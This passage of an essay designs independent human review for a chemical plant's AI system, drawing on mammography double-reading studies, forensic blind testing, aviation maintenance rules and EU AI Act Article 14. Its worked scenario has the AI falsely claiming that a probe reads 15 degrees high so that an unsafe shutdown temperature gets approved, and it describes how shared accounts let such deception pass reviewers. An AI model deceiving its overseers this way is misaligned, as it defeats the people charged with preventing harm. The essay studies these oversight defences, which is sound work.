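The same study supports assigning reviewers at random. A minority of examiners made a disproportionate share of the errors, so a randomly chosen second examiner was likely to be more accurate than the one who had just made a mistake. Random assignment also separates colleagues who have come to trust each other's work and prevents anyone from picking a lenient reviewer. It requires a pool of qualified people, which a plant with one process engineer doesn't have. It also doesn't protect against an argument that would fool everyone in the pool.

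### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening provides better evidence on misses, because a cancer that both radiologists overlooked often shows up later. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first radiologist's recalls found 616 cancers, and a blinded second radiologist's additional recalls found 82 more. The second radiologist also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer, more than six for each additional cancer found.

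Adding a second reader doesn't have to increase false alarms. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and Stinton, 2018) found that a second reader led to fewer recalls and more detected cancers in more than 800,000 English mammograms. English centres send disagreements to a third reader or a group, who can overrule an unnecessary recall. The benefit may be smaller than it looks, because the cancers that only the second reader found tended to be small and low-grade, and might never have caused harm.

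Those figures measure the value of having a second reader, but the evidence conflicts on whether that reader also needs to be blinded. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the screenings of 1,119,191 women in England and compared the results with an earlier Dutch study.

| | Dutch study | English study |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when the readers disagree | The woman is recalled | A third reader or a group decides |
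| Share of cancers caught, second reader not blind | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| Share of cancers caught, second reader blind | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| Women recalled, second reader not blind | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Women recalled, second reader blind | 3.3% | 4.0% |

In the Dutch study, screening missed 16.9% of cancers with blinding and 24.5% without it. In the English study, blinding made no difference to the share of cancers missed, but a slightly higher proportion of the women recalled had cancer (22.1% with blinding, 20.6% without).

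In the English data, second readers copied decisions to recall a woman, but there was no sign that they copied decisions not to. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader did not recall her, the second recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not they could see that decision.

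This matters to the plant, where the danger is that the engineer copies the operator's approval. One explanation is that the first reader gives about 95% of women an all-clear, so the second reader learns very little from seeing another one. If nearly all proposals at the plant are sound, the operator's signature may influence the engineer less than the cascade examples suggested. But blinding did seem to help under the Dutch rule, which is closer to the plant's because a single reader's objection was enough to trigger action.

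Cooper and colleagues did not assign blinding at random. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, which copying can't explain because the second reader had not yet decided. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may decide differently when they expect a colleague to see their verdict, that practice at reading independently may change how they work, or that the centres that used blinding may have differed in other ways. On balance, hiding verdicts seems worth doing at the plant because its drawbacks are small, though it can delay a decision and increase disagreements. It does not protect reviewers from misleading evidence that they both see.

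### Opposite orders and separate visits

Two tired readers may also miss the same cases near the end of a batch. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested an easy remedy in a randomised trial with 1,194,147 women. In half of the batches, the second reader read the mammograms in the opposite order to the first reader.

Reading in opposite orders made no significant difference to how often the readers detected cancer (0.88% of women, against 0.87% with the same order). They also disagreed about equally often (3.43% against 3.48%), although they should have disagreed more if their attention lapsed at different points. Perhaps attention doesn't fall enough over a typical batch of 35 for the order to matter.

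The trial is good evidence against relying on staggered timing to counter ordinary tiredness, but nobody in it chose when the hard cases arrived. In the earlier example, a source that waited until all three approvers were tired got a harmful change through 2.7% of the time. If the plant released each proposal to each approver at a separate random time during the following week, the source would gain nothing by waiting and the figure would fall back to 0.1%, though decisions would take longer.

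Airlines stagger work on engines because a mechanic who fits a part wrongly on one engine may well do the same on the next. In 1983, mechanics left the seals off oil plugs on all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three lost oil on a flight from Miami. American rules for twin-engine aircraft on routes far from airports now generally forbid the same maintenance on both engines during one visit. An airline that can't avoid this must use different mechanics or have a second qualified person supervise, and somebody must test the work afterwards.

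It is hard to tell how many double failures staggering has prevented. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, says that precise statistics on maintenance errors are unavailable and that such errors can stay hidden for a long time. Staggering works best when the first mistake is found before anyone repeats it. The plant could change the alarm on one reactor and wait a month before changing the other. That would keep one bad approval from affecting both reactors, unless the new setting is dangerous only at other times of year.

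### Bad cases slipped in among the real ones

Undark (2026) reports that the Houston Forensic Science Center mixes mock samples with known answers into its ordinary casework, so its analysts can't tell a real case from a test. In the Netherlands, police created 21 firearms cases in 2015 and 2016 and submitted them to the national forensic institute as real ones. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues report in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* that these cases produced 53 conclusions. That is a small sample for so much work, because even if all 53 were correct, they would rule out only error rates above about 5.5%.

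Seeded cases help keep a whole team from becoming inattentive when almost everything it reviews is fine. They also let the plant measure its joint miss rate under real working conditions. Someone has to write these cases, and a control outside the review chain must stop any test change that reviewers approve from reaching the reactor.

Test proposals also have to be hard enough. Scurich and Albright complain that firearms examiners take commercial proficiency tests designed to be fairly easy, then cite their scores in court. In the 2023 test, about 98% of responses correctly ruled out a bullet from a different type of gun. For the other three bullets, only about a third of responses correctly ruled them out, and 19% were false matches. Reviewers at a plant whose test proposals contained only absurd alarm limits would get similarly flattering scores. Some of the test proposals should come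 with misleading arguments written by someone other than the AI system, and the system shouldn't be able to tell which proposals are tests.

### Article 14 and the word "separately"

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

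The fingerprint experts changed their verdicts even though researchers had told them to ignore the context, which suggests that awareness alone is a weak defence. Awareness is also hard to inspect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and expensive experiments in the many settings where people oversee AI. An inspector can quickly check a training certificate, but the certificate won't show how often the person catches a wrong output.

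Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Recognising faces in a crowd is an obvious example, and the European Commission's *Biometrics* also lists software that finds selected people in media archives. An organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This rule covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law considers it disproportionate there.

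None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

"Separately" presumably means that each person must do their own check, so a countersignature wouldn't be enough, but it does not seem to require different information. The article doesn't say what evidence each person should see or whether the second may know the first one's verdict. Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the two people may work for the same organisation and one of them may be the system's operator. It adds that having the system log both checks could be sufficient. Two colleagues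 could therefore probably comply by looking at the same suggested match on the same screen, one after the other.

Both people would still start from a database's closest match, as the FBI's examiners did with Mayfield, which would give their errors a strong common cause. An organisation that wanted independent checks would have to do more than the text requires, for example by having the second person describe the face in the original footage before seeing the system's candidate.

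### A new procedure for the plant

The plant can combine several of these measures:

1. The AI system submits the exact setting it wants and a two-page case for it, and can't edit either afterwards.
2. The operator reads the case and records a verdict.
3. The engineer sees the proposed setting but not the case. The engineer takes raw sensor records straight from the recorder, recalculates the pressures, temperatures and response time, and records a verdict.
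4. The engineer then reads the case. It may turn an approval into a refusal, but a refusal stands until somebody produces new evidence that doesn't come from the AI system.
5. The board sees both verdicts only after the operator and the engineer have recorded them. It compares the setting with the limits in the original safety analysis, then decides.
6. In an emergency, the incident lead uses a separate thermometer, a paper procedure and a direct telephone line to the duty engineer.

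Now the AI system again proposes raising the shutdown temperature from 180°C to 195°C and falsely claims that the probe reads 15 degrees too high. The engineer hasn't read that claim and so doesn't subtract 15 degrees from the records. The engineer calculates that 195°C is unsafe and refuses the change. When the engineer later reads the claim about the probe, the refusal still stands, and the next step is to test the probe.

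The table shows the estimated benefit if the system makes ten harmful proposals a year, each with a misleading account. People who rely on the account miss 80% of these proposals, while an engineer or incident lead with separate information misses 10%. As before, every unsafe setting eventually makes the reaction overheat.

| Arrangement | Serious outcomes per year | One every |
|---|---|---|
| All five depend on the AI system's account | 3.3 | 4 months |
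| The engineer has separate information | 0.41 | 2.4 years |
| The engineer and the incident lead do | 0.051 | 20 years |
| As above, but the board follows any two approvals | 0.064 | 16 years |
| Engineer and lead separate, but one bad sensor misleads both in 2% of cases | 0.15 | 6.6 years |

The inputs are invented, but the comparison suggests where to spend money. Whether the board reasons independently hardly matters here, because it relies on the same misleading account. A sensor shared by the engineer and the incident lead matters much more, even if it rarely fails, so the lead needs a separate thermometer. If the same contractor calibrates both instruments badly, some of that dependence returns.

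The checks are still not fully independent. The operator and the alarm responder still rely on the AI system, and all five people work for the same management, which may want fewer shutdowns. A change that is hard to judge from raw records is hard for everyone who uses them, and the system could concentrate on such changes because it still chooses what to propose. The operator may also repeat the system's case to the engineer in conversation before step 3.

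### What the engineer gives up

The most common objection to blinding is that it deprives reviewers of useful context. An engineer who hasn't read the case may not know that the plant changed its catalyst last week, and so could approve a harmful change or refuse a sound one. Step 4 addresses the first risk by letting the engineer read the case later but use it only to refuse a change, so reading it can't lead to more harmful approvals. Some sound changes will still have to wait until somebody finds independent evidence for them, and that delay could cause harm if the change would fix a dangerous fault. The plant should therefore keep its exception for restoring the last setting that passed a full safety analysis.

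The procedure also assumes that a person can judge the change from raw data, but some systems are too complex for that. Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight may sometimes be impossible. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it. If an engineer can't evaluate the change without the AI system's case for it, hiding that case would only make the engineer guess instead of being misled into approving the change.

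A reviewer often needs to answer a narrower question than whether the whole system will work. An engineer may not be able to follow how the AI system arrived at a new temperature profile for a reactor, but can still check that every temperature in it stays below 185°C. Simple software could help, as long as the engineer chooses the inputs and somebody has tested the program on problems with known answers. If the engineer can't answer even the narrow question, the plant should reject the change or try it where failure would be harmless, and in either case shouldn't count the engineer's signature as a safety check.

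A second AI adviser may help less than expected because it could share the first one's errors. Kohli's nine AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. Suppose a second adviser misses 10% of harmful changes overall but half of those that the first adviser wrongly calls safe. A manager who looked only at the overall rate would expect it to catch nine in ten of the changes the first adviser missed, but it would catch only five in ten. It would probably do worse still if it read the first adviser's summary, because it would then be relying on the same account.

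The plant should give a second adviser the raw records and test it on proposals that the first one got wrong. Buying it from another company may help, though two companies can train their models on much the same data. It is also safer to let the second adviser send a proposal back for closer review than to skip a review because it approved. Then, if it shares the first system's blind spot and raises no objection, the engineer still has to do the calculation.
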